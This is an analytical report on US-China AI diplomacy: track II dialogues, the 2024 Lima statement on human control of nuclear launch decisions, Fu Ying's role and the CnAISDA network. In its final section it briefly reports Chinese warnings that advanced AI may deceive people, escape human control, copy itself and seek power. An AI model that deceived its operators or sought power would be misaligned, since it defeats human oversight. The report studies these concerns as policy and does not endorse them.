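No text published before 14 May is known to have used track II talks to predict that Chinese officials would engage on military AI or extreme risks. There is therefore no known evidence that Americans came to Geneva expecting the officials to share the concerns of friendly Chinese experts. Hass wrote on X that he and Kahl had drawn up their agenda "to support planning" for the official talks (Afternoon Tea For You, 2024, *X posts about the U.S.-China track II dialogue on AI*). American technology experts quoted in The Independent hoped that the official meeting would offer a glimpse of Beijing's thinking, which suggests that they didn't believe they already had one.

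One participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without track II, AI probably wouldn't have been among the results of the Woodside summit, because officials needed help to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. This claim, from someone with a stake in it, is about track II's influence on the decision to hold talks, and doesn't show what the Chinese would say once they began. Private briefings might have conveyed more. The same participant described former officials debriefing their old colleagues "over a beer", but such conversations leave no public record.

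The American delegation arrived in Geneva with high hopes, according to the Los Angeles Times. Those hopes had another source in the Woodside meeting, where Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI. Officials had described only modest goals to reporters, but they may have hoped for more than they announced. If the Americans did read too much into anyone's words before Geneva, the best-documented candidates are China's president and foreign minister, whom an analyst would normally rank as the best guides to Beijing's positions.

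## Human control of nuclear weapons: from expert talks to the leaders' statement

Chinese and American experts agreed in private talks that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2023 a newspaper reported that Biden and Xi were about to agree to the same principle, but they did not do so until a year later, in Lima.

### What the experts said about it

At Brookings' online event in January 2025, Colin Kahl said the experts in the dialogue with Tsinghua shared "the aim to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions". He was proud that the two presidents had endorsed the principle two months earlier. But he did not quote a joint text or say when the experts had agreed on the principle.

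Jacquelyn Schneider said her first scenarios for the dialogue's exercises included AI and the use of nuclear weapons, and that the teams were able to discuss the subject. Lu Chuanying recalled that almost everyone in the exercises stressed the need to keep AI under human control, though he was speaking about the battlefield in general.

None of the three Chinese panellists mentioned the presidents' statement, and Xiao Qian left it out of a list of the dialogue's main work. Xu's (2025) report on the event for the state newspaper China Daily, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, does not mention nuclear weapons. The people who publicly linked the talks to the statement were Kahl and Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue. Forrest went further and said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

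### A pledge reported a year too early

A few days before Biden met Xi at Woodside in November 2023, the South China Morning Post published an exclusive by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*. It reported that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. It attributed this to "two sources familiar with the matter". That phrase doesn't show whether the sources were Chinese or American, or whether they were officials, scholars or business people, so readers couldn't judge their seniority or how close they were to either government.

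Other outlets repeated the story, some less carefully. BNN Bloomberg (2023) said it came from two unidentified people. Fox News, which got the story from Business Insider, began its article with "President Biden is set to strike a deal with China" and added that the leaders were expected to sign an agreement.

The subject itself was plausible. Earlier that week Secretary of State Antony Blinken had mentioned a shared interest in regulating AI in nuclear command, according to Chatham House's *Biden–Xi meeting* (2023). In interviews for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said the White House wanted to discuss the issue with China, and Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, called it "the lowest-hanging fruit".

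But specialists doubted before the summit that it would produce a "ban", because neither government had shown any sign of accepting binding limits. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, wrote that he would be "shocked if they go so far as a pledge" and had heard that a working group was more likely. The day before the summit, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) correctly predicted official talks on AI. When Semafor asked the Chinese embassy for details, its spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, replied that think tanks and experts from the two countries had been discussing AI. He cited these unofficial talks to avoid a question about official ones, and did not confirm a pledge.

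The summit produced only an agreement to talk. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". The readout doesn't mention AI in nuclear command or in drones. Breaking Defense's *Still ways to go before mil-to-mil talks with China restart* (2023) quotes a National Security Council official as saying that Biden had "just very briefly touched on AI".

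The sources may have mistaken one government's proposal to discuss the subject for a result, but outsiders can't check this because the sources are anonymous. The report was wrong about the summit, and the ban on AI in drones never came. Still, a reader who dismissed it entirely would have missed a sign that nuclear command was under discussion.

### American requests and the refusal in Seoul

By 2023 the United States, Britain and France had already made a broad commitment to human control, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the State Department included it in a declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to join, but later took it out. China was not the only country to hesitate. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's senior arms control official, explained the removal by saying that many countries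 had welcomed the commitment but that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion.

American officials then publicly asked Beijing for the pledge. The Japan Times (2024) reported that on 2 May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department said Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". That summer Tarun Chhabra, who had co-chaired the Geneva talks, said that all countries should sign up to the principle. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, the White House had by then disclosed that China had refused to commit itself. The refusal may be consistent with the earlier report that the Chinese in Geneva wanted to prevent a computer-triggered nuclear war, since a government can share an aim without promising anything.

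In March 2024 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, already came close to the American position when he said in a speech there that countries should keep relevant weapon systems "under human control at all times". Rick Waters and Jeremy Chan of the consultancy Eurasia Group inferred that China agreed with the principle, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Chan suggested that Beijing might not say so explicitly because it wanted the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States would not.

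On 10 September 2024, a summit in Seoul on the responsible use of military AI adopted a "Blueprint for Action". China sent a delegation but did not endorse the text. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*, 61 countries endorsed it and 30 attended but did not. Fortune published the AFP news agency's story as *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

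The blueprint, REAIM (2024), isn't legally binding and doesn't ban anything, although that headline makes it sound like a treaty on nuclear weapons. Its 20 points cover subjects such as international law, testing, data and help for developing countries. Nuclear weapons appear in part of point five, which calls human control "especially crucial" and repeats the American, British and French wording almost exactly.

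A government could have objected to many other parts of the blueprint. Point 19, for example, acknowledges the American declaration on military AI, which China had not joined. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China often resisted the word "responsible" as politically charged. That objection can't be the whole explanation, because China endorsed a more modest text at the first summit in the series, in The Hague in 2023, as Lee points out in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning gave no reason for opting out, according to Fox News. She referred reporters to Xi's own initiative on AI governance.

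The refusal was an official act, but it was poor evidence of Beijing's position on nuclear launch decisions, and the experts' private agreement was a better guide in this case. An analyst who took the refusal as a rejection of human control would have had to correct that reading within ten weeks.

### What the presidents said in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. Three official texts report the result: the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024); the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024); and a longer account by the ministry's spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

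| Text | Nuclear weapons | Military AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| American readout | Biden and Xi "affirmed" that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | They stressed the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" |
| Chinese readout | The same wording, except that the two men "stressed" the need and did not "affirm" it | Not mentioned |
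| Chinese spokesperson's account | The same wording as the American readout, including "affirmed" | They stressed the need for "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The ministry posted its spokesperson's account, which confirmed the sentence on military AI, less than four hours after the readout. An analyst who compared only the two governments' readouts could have wrongly concluded that China had refused the sentence.

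In Chinese, the nuclear clause reads 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, as Han and Yang reported for Xinhua. Grammatically, this could also be translated as "maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", but the ministry's English version matches the American one. The clause does not mention AI in any of the three English texts, but the surrounding paragraph does.

China had not made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser described it modestly as a basic principle to build on, and said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, Sullivan said he couldn't speak to its decision-making. He confirmed that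 there had been no such agreement at Woodside, which resolves the question raised by the 2023 press report.

The Lima statement has the highest authority in Godwin and Miller's ranking, since China's president made it. But it covers less than the clause in the Seoul text. If an AI system analysed radar data and warned a president of incoming missiles, and the president then decided whether to launch, humans would still control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Seoul clause would also require human control of, and involvement in, the analysis, because the analysis informs the decision.

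### How much the experts contributed

Kahl said only that the presidents had endorsed a principle on which the experts agreed. He did not say that one caused the other. Concordia AI's newsletter gives the credit to the governments and writes that the official talks in Geneva "produced" the agreement, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. There were at least six possible routes to the statement, and several may have mattered at once:

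| Possible route | What is known | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Track II talks | The experts agreed on the principle and sent reports to both governments | A dated expert text with the Lima wording, or an official who recalls using one |
| Direct American requests | Dean and Chhabra asked publicly in 2024 | Drafts that show who proposed the sentence and when China accepted it |
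| The Geneva talks | Officials reportedly discussed the danger of accidental nuclear war | Minutes, or later messages between the delegations |
| Sullivan's channel to Wang Yi | Preparations for Lima began with Sullivan's visit to Beijing in August 2024 | Accounts from people who took part |
| Talks among the five recognised nuclear powers | Dean said he would welcome a statement there too | A draft that diplomats circulated in that group |
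| China's existing policy | Zhang Jun had called for human control of weapons | Earlier Chinese military documents with the same rule |

The American requests have the best evidence behind them, because they were specific, came first and named China. Washington already held the principle, so it didn't need the experts to suggest it. If the track II talks made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, where reports from Chinese participants could have reassured officials that they would give up little by agreeing to the sentence. Forrest's claim about the glossary is harder to accept, because the American glossary came out only three months before Lima and nobody has shown that Chinese officials needed it in order to agree.

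Three days before the meeting, American officials briefed reporters on what they expected. They praised the Sullivan–Wang channel and the official conversations about AI but did not mention the experts, according to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2024). This is weak evidence against track II's influence, since officials seldom credit outsiders. The same officials also did not mention the nuclear statement, which they must have been negotiating by then, and told reporters not to expect "a long list of outcomes or deliverables".

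"Human control" is a common phrase, unlike "Near-Arctic State", so its appearance in an official text is little evidence of a particular author's influence. The American formula covered informing, deciding and executing, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision. If the shorter version first appeared in a paper by the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, the case that they influenced the statement would be much stronger. On present evidence, the talks may have made the statement easier to reach, but the two governments could well have reached it without them.

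### Sun Chenghao's proposals and the official position in 2026

The experts have since gone into much more detail than the governments. In CISS's 2026 report, Sun Chenghao proposes dividing nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, from deployment to decision-making, and identifying the risks that AI would create at each. The two countries could then agree on "red lines". He considers it unrealistic to ban AI completely from nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack, help them decide and carry their orders. He also thinks both sides should consider "the potential benefits of AI-nuclear integration".

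Sun also wants to apply human control to other strategic weapons, and suggests that track II talks begin by defining which ones. He wants China and the United States to persuade other nuclear powers, "such as the U.K., France, and Russia", to adopt the principle. Britain and France had adopted it before China did, leaving only Russia of the three to persuade, and a foreign ministry drafting a real proposal would be unlikely to overlook that.

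Sun's essay is also unreliable on what the presidents agreed. He says they agreed to ensure that nuclear weapons "are always under human control", but the official texts refer only to the decision to use them. Quoting his summary would overstate what Xi committed China to.

It would be a worse mistake to cite Sun's view of a ban as Beijing's position. He is a university scholar and can't commit the government or the armed forces. More importantly, no known Chinese official text addresses the question he is answering. The Lima sentence is consistent with his view, but equally consistent with a Chinese rule that keeps AI out of nuclear command altogether.

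Sun's essay is some evidence that Beijing was not about to propose a complete ban. If it had been, a scholar at a state university would probably not have called the idea unrealistic in an English report from his own institute. The essay is almost no help in judging which uses of AI Beijing would accept, because Sun could have written the same paragraph whether officials had already chosen those uses or had not discussed them.

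In an article published around Trump's visit in May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also included red lines for AI in nuclear command among the subjects suitable for cooperation. Her article adds only a little evidence because, although she and Sun work in different cities, both were writing for the same occasion and could start from the Lima statement. Their agreement suggests that Chinese scholars are allowed to discuss the subject publicly, but it doesn't suggest that the military has drawn up a list.

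As of early December 2026, the Lima sentence apparently remains China's most specific official commitment on AI and nuclear weapons. China is not known to have withdrawn it, extended it or explained how it applies to early warning and communications. Xi has since called more broadly for keeping AI under human control, but he hasn't clarified these points. Beijing didn't clarify them when it announced the new AI dialogue in May, and it gave no details of the dialogue's scope.

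The broader texts on military AI have not filled the gap. China and the United States both declined to endorse the principles proposed at a later summit in the same series as Seoul, according to upGrad's *US and China Refuse to Sign AI Warfare Pact*. An American negotiator who wants to know whether Beijing would let AI analyse warnings of a nuclear attack can read Sun for possible compromises, but has no official Chinese text to quote.

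## Fu Ying and the China AI Safety and Development Association

Fu Ying, who helped start the Brookings dialogue, is probably the Chinese speaker on AI safety whom foreign audiences know best. In February 2025 she introduced many of them to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions meant as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Both are hard to classify because Fu no longer speaks for the state, as she once did, and CnAISDA has no known place in the government despite its national name.

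### A former spokeswoman

Fu was ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and Britain before she became a vice foreign minister in 2010. From 2013 to 2017 she was the spokeswoman for the annual sessions of China's legislature, and she also chaired its Foreign Affairs Committee. She founded CISS at Tsinghua in 2018. Foreign journalists who covered her press conferences knew her as someone whose job was to state official positions, which may be one reason some still hear her that way.

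She took up AI soon after leaving office. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The government had already called for safe and controllable AI in its 2017 development plan, so on this point she was following policy.

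Three later statements can be set beside the official texts closest to them:

| Date | Fu's statement | Official text shortly before | Official text shortly after |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | China and the United States should build a global system for governing AI | Global Data Security Initiative, September 2020 | Ethical norms for AI and a position paper on military AI, both 2021 |
| February 2025 | The two countries must cooperate to keep AI under control | A top leader's warning in Davos about unrestrained AI competition, January 2025 | The Chinese ambassador's call in Washington for cooperation on AI governance, March 2025 |
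| February 2026 | Countries should cooperate on catastrophic AI risks | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Agreement on a US–China AI dialogue, May 2026 |

Fu wrote her 2020 essay for the magazine *Noema* with John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. Newspapers also carried her appeal for joint governance that month, including The Star in *China-US relations* (2020). Her appeal focused on AI and the United States, so it went further than the September initiative, which was about data and addressed every country. Beijing's paper on military AI, published a year later, also addressed all countries. Official talks with Washington on AI did not begin until 2024.

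Fu writes in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* that her institute's project with Brookings worked on norms against using AI weapons on civilian infrastructure such as nuclear power plants and large dams. These norms were not entirely new, since China already belonged to a 1977 treaty that restricts attacks on such plants and dams with any weapon.

### Paris, February 2025

Fu's best-documented remarks are those she made in Paris on 10 February, at a forum the Tony Blair Institute ran during the AI Action Summit. She shared the stage with Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*.

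Newspapers gave most space to her warning that the United States and China would find a way to keep AI under control if they worked together, but that if they stayed at odds, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". The South China Morning Post and the state news agency Xinhua both reported versions of it. According to CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), however, she was recalling what she had told Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in Beijing in 2019. An analyst who took the warning as Beijing's response to Donald Trump's return to office would have misdated it by more than five years. Fu had held this view through three American presidential terms, so her repeating it revealed very little about what Beijing wanted in 2025.

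Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing gave the official position in Paris as Xi's special representative. On the same day, he offered to work with other countries to promote AI development, safeguard security and share achievements, according to China Daily's *Chinese Vice-Premier* (2025). But Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes his delegation as "quite low-key", so Fu was the livelier Chinese voice.

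The nearest official match to her 2019 remark came on 23 October 2026, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States can and must work together to develop and govern AI so that it always remains under human control, according to a Xinhua report in Russian. He left out her warning about what happens if they fail. The match is weak evidence of her influence, because the two presidents had already agreed on an AI dialogue in May, Xi had called for human control in July, and the science ministry's ethical norms had used similar words in 2021.

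Fu teased Bengio, thanking him for a "very, very long" report and saying that the Chinese translation came to about 400 pages and that she had not finished it. They then disagreed about open-source AI. Fu argued that people find and fix a system's faults sooner when anyone can inspect it, and that the secrecy of the big companies was more worrying. Bengio answered that criminals could misuse open systems, but conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's open-source assistant than in ChatGPT.

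The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* described "heated exchanges" between Fu and Bengio, while CISS, her own institute, called them a "lively discussion" and added that Fu found a sentence in Bengio's report thought-provoking. The BBC also quoted her as saying that the Chinese "move faster" than the West "but it's full of problems". CISS left out that remark, her frankest, and wrote more mildly that risks and challenges have emerged.

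Fu did not present her defence of open source as government policy. On the panel, she attributed it to China's academics and companies. Two days later, in her newspaper article *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, she introduced the argument with "The way I understand it". Some readers missed these qualifications. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* called her a "representative of China". Xinhua was more careful, and China Daily headlined the Xinhua story *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025).

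One of her Paris statements deserved more weight than the rest. Asked why China had no AI safety institute, she replied that it had set up an equivalent network "with government support". This was a factual claim about her own government, made in public while a vice-premier was in the city. As a retired vice minister, she would have had a good deal to lose by inventing it, whereas she could call for cooperation regardless of what officials were planning.

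### Munich, February 2026

Much less is recorded about Munich. Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the city's annual security conference, according to a single line in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. CISS and Brookings had just spent two days there discussing one such risk, loss of control. CISS also helped run a workshop on preparing for AI-driven crises, as Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported.

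*Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference*, China Policy's summary of Fu's reflections, covers the American secretary of state's courteous tone, Europe's divided view of China, and Japan's warnings about Beijing, but mentions technology only in passing. Wang Yi also attended, and his keynote, *Joining Hands to Set the Ship of History on the Right Course* (Wang 2026), began with the state of the world order. An analyst who had only Fu's one reported line on AI might have overestimated how much the subject occupied her that week.

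Three months later the two presidents agreed on an AI dialogue. Her appeal was consistent with that outcome, but Zhao Hai of CASS had been more specific in January, when he asked for the official talks to resume. *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference* (Jiang, 2026) reports that European and American experts there also raised the idea of an intergovernmental line for AI crises. Jiang Tianjiao, a Fudan University researcher who attended, thought hard questions remained about who should report an incident, to whom and how quickly. Nothing published links Fu to the incident channel the governments announced in September.

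### What a retired diplomat keeps and loses

Fu has kept her foreign contacts and receives invitations that few professors get. Days after the Paris summit, she took a delegation of scholars to the 2025 Munich conference, where she discussed the South China Sea on a panel with the serving Philippine foreign secretary, according to CISS's *Making Waves* (2025). She must also have kept the Chinese government's trust, since she travels and publishes so freely while other retired officials face the restrictions that Jia Qingguo complained about.

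Fu would know which concessions a Chinese minister could never defend at home, and this may be the most useful knowledge she has kept. A foreign negotiator can learn it from her even if she has no idea what the minister currently intends. In Paris she criticised American efforts to block China's technological progress and advised each country to respect the other's "core interests", a standard diplomatic phrase.

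Since leaving office, Fu Ying no longer speaks on government instructions. Other governments can assume that an offer from a serving vice minister has been approved, but they can't assume this about an offer from Fu. She also can't sign agreements for China, which endorsed the Paris summit's closing statement through its official delegation. She has presumably lost routine access to current government papers as well. Her essay lists many Chinese AI policies, from the 2019 principles to the safety framework of September 2025, all of which were already public.

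Fu applies the same test to Americans. In that essay she praises the proposals for cooperation by Kissinger and his co-authors, but warns that they "do not reflect the U.S. government's actual position". Kissinger was a former secretary of state who still had easy access to leaders in both capitals. Her warning applies equally to her own proposals, which do not necessarily reflect Beijing's position.

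Zhou Bo, a senior fellow at CISS, is usually introduced by Western newspapers and broadcasters as a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army, often with his post at Tsinghua added. The description is accurate but may mislead more than "former vice minister" does, because so few people with a Chinese military background talk to foreign media that audiences can easily take one of them to speak for the whole army. Zhou's rank was one below major general, and his career was in dealing with foreign armed forces, including work in the defence ministry's office for international military cooperation. He is therefore a good source on how Chinese officers conduct talks, but a much weaker one on which AI systems the army is testing. Yao Yunzhu, by contrast, was still serving when she corrected the misreading of the 2013 white paper.

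### Who built CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA's origins to a small group of well-connected experts, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. The group included Fu; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Several had already warned about extreme AI risks.

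The idea of an AI safety institute came from abroad. Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which China attended. The following June, Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese one. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, and some people took this as a sign that an institute was coming.

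Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent China's AI safety institute. A foreign government that picked one of them as its partner that autumn would have risked choosing a group that did not get the role. One good clue to the outcome was a slide Zeng showed at the United Nations in September 2024, which named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA appeared five months later.

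CnAISDA held its launch event in Paris on 11 February 2025. Its eight founding members, as listed in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), are:

- two universities, Peking and Tsinghua
- two Shanghai research bodies, the Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
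- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation
- two bodies under the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

The network is centred on Tsinghua and uses the university's address and telephone number. Fu has been its main public spokesperson, although Singer and colleagues found no mention of her on the network's website.

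The founders chose the name with some care, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The Chinese name also uses the word for "network", which describes the body better than "association". The launch document differs slightly too, with the English version calling for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks and the Chinese version calling only for early warning. Both versions say the world should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. That is difficult once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, so the document is in tension with Fu's defence of open source the day before.

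### What backing it has, and what it cannot do

For some months, the main evidence that CnAISDA had official support was its leaders' claim. Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but could not establish which part of the government was behind the support, though they suggested the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an update by the same three researchers in AI Frontiers, reports that an official from that commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing by October 2025. This is better evidence than Fu's remark, but backing can mean anything from money to permission, and no published decision defines CnAISDA's powers. The World AI Cooperation Organization, by contrast, is based on an agreement that the legislature has ratified.

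CnAISDA also had no staff, budget or research team of its own in 2025, and its website was only in English. The British institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time employees. It tests advanced models itself, whereas CnAISDA was not set up to test models and cannot order Chinese companies to hand them over.

Its members can do some of this work under their own names. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to the risks covered by its safety benchmark. In March TC260, the country's main standards body for AI safety, created a working group on the subject. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory chairs it, and Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. Both also appear among CnAISDA's leaders, so a foreigner who meets them at one of its events may be talking to people who will help write Chinese standards, though at TC260 rather than at CnAISDA.

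CnAISDA's influence on policy is harder to show. Singer and colleagues took the Politburo's April 2025 study session as a sign that the group might be shaping leaders' thinking, partly because Xi called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. But the Cybersecurity Law had used almost the same list since 2017, which weakens the inference. Xi's description of AI's risks as "unprecedented" was newer, but many people besides CnAISDA's founders had been saying the same.

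The researchers had named the July 2025 Shanghai AI conference as an early test of the group's influence in China. CnAISDA hosted well-attended panels there and reissued Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments with slightly more on extreme risks. DeepSeek had signed the first version but not the second. Premier Li Qiang announced support for the new international organization at the conference, and CnAISDA received no new powers.

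A year later, CnAISDA was still mainly hosting events. On 18 July 2026, the day after Xi opened that year's conference, it held a closed evening meeting on testing advanced AI. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. One co-host was the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, which belongs to the state's foreign-language publishing group. The organisers said CnAISDA would deepen exchanges with foreign safety institutes while "Representing China". As of early December 2026, it is not known to have gained a budget, testing powers or a part in the new government dialogue with the United States.

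### Two ways to get them wrong

Writers have more often mistaken CnAISDA for an arm of the state than for a private club. Silicon UK called it "official". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) was more cautious, saying that the Chinese government "appears" to have put forward its equivalent of an AI safety institute. AI Frontiers described CnAISDA's relationship with the government as ambiguous but still called it an "authoritative formal channel". Fu has added to the confusion by writing in her essay that China "established" the association.

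The mistake would matter most to a foreign institute that wanted to test models jointly. It might negotiate with CnAISDA for months and then discover that it needed separate agreements with CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the companies. Misreading Fu's role would probably lead to a false headline, or a briefing that presents her view of open source as a government commitment. Beijing could restrict the release of model weights the following month without contradicting its own statements.

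Treating CnAISDA as private could do more damage. An American laboratory that thought of it as a group of scholars might share details of a dangerous flaw in its model, forgetting that two of the members answer to a Chinese ministry. The laboratory could also face legal trouble at home, because in March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. Ordinary conversation is still allowed, but it is unclear what technical work on AI is allowed.

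Nobody is likely to mistake Fu for a private citizen in the same way. But officials who have learned to discount her appeals for cooperation may ignore the rest of what she says. If they had done that in Paris, they would have missed that Beijing was backing a counterpart to their own safety institutes, which she mentioned between a familiar warning and a joke about a 400-page report.

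## Chinese warnings about losing control of AI, and what Western readers made of them

Several of the scientists who founded CnAISDA had warned for years that people might lose control of advanced AI, meaning that a system would act against its operators' wishes and they would be unable to stop it. By 2026 official Chinese technical documents and a speech by Xi had also referred to losing control of AI. Some Western readers took the scientists' warnings as a sign that Beijing was alarmed, while others saw them as propaganda meant to slow American companies down.

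### Warnings and official texts, 2021–2026

An early warning came from Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University. In 2021, he and his co-authors wrote about a future AI that could keep improving itself until it far surpassed people. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, notes that Gao had also led a Politburo study session on AI, so he was not a marginal figure.

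The table lists such warnings beside official texts from the same years. The framework in the right-hand column is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has issued in three versions under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China.

| Date | Academics | Official texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Gao: without countermeasures, the result "will inevitably be catastrophic" | Science ministry's expert committee: "ensure that AI is always under human control" |
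| July 2023 | Zeng Yi, at the UN Security Council: a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind" | Ambassador Zhang Jun, also at the Council: "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" |
| October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and foreign co-authors: possible "marginalization or extinction of humanity" | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative: "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
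| July 2024 | Yao: research must urgently shift towards safety | Party plenum: "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| September 2024 | | Framework 1.0: future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power |
| April 2025 | | Politburo session: "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| June 2025 | Yao: sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" | |
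| September 2025 | | Framework 2.0: "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| April 2026 | Zeng: no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" | |
| July 2026 | | Xi in Shanghai: "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | | Framework 3.0: 防范失控 ("prevent loss of control") |

The two groups of authors overlap. Xue chaired the expert committee that wrote the 2021 norms, and two years later Xi's initiative used almost the same sentence about human control. This is probably the best evidence that these scholars supplied official wording, though Chinese leaders had been calling for "controllable" AI since at least 2018. TC260 also drafts its framework with outsiders, and research institutes and companies worked on the latest version, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

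Translation makes the official texts harder to compare with the warnings. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a sentence about AI *anquan* may concern a runaway system, a hacked one or a chatbot that discusses forbidden politics. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. Sheehan thinks that when leaders used it in earlier years, they mostly meant that China should control its own technology. The Politburo readout of April 2025 used it in that sense, calling for "independent and controllable" chips and software. *Shikong* (失控), the term for loss of control, is less ambiguous, so its appearance in a speech by Xi attracted attention.

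### The Economist's question about Xi

On 25 August 2024 The Economist asked in a headline whether Xi was an "AI doomer", someone who believes AI may well destroy humanity. The magazine called that July's plenum Xi's "clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously". It noted that the plenum's official report listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and for the first time called for monitoring AI safety. The magazine took "AI safety" here to refer to the technology's potential to endanger humans. MIRI quoted the article's central passage in the April 2026 version of its memo.

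The Economist relied on the right sort of document, a decision of the Central Committee, but it may have been wrong to infer one man's beliefs from a single clause.

Two days later Sheehan published a more careful reading of the same clause. The clause came directly after a line on cybersecurity, in a subsection on public security that also covered food and drug safety and biosecurity. The plenum dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the leadership had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, which supports part of The Economist's argument. He then checked the Party's later commentaries on the decision. The official explainer, the more authoritative of the two, mentioned jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations" but none of the extreme risks. An opinion article in *People's Daily* came closer to the scientists' concerns by calling for research on keeping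 large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

TC260 released its first AI safety governance framework on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The framework included China's first explicit official scenario of future AI escaping control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 wrote that it could not rule out such systems becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control.

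Xi himself took longer to warn about losing control of AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS, writing in DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai speech, knew of no earlier time he had mentioned losing control of AI in particular. He had raised the danger in January 2026, but at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. The Shanghai speech came almost two years after The Economist's article, and it doesn't show that he is a doomer. Arcesati thought it unclear whether China's leaders were worried about AI systems developing goals of their own. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested to her a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power.

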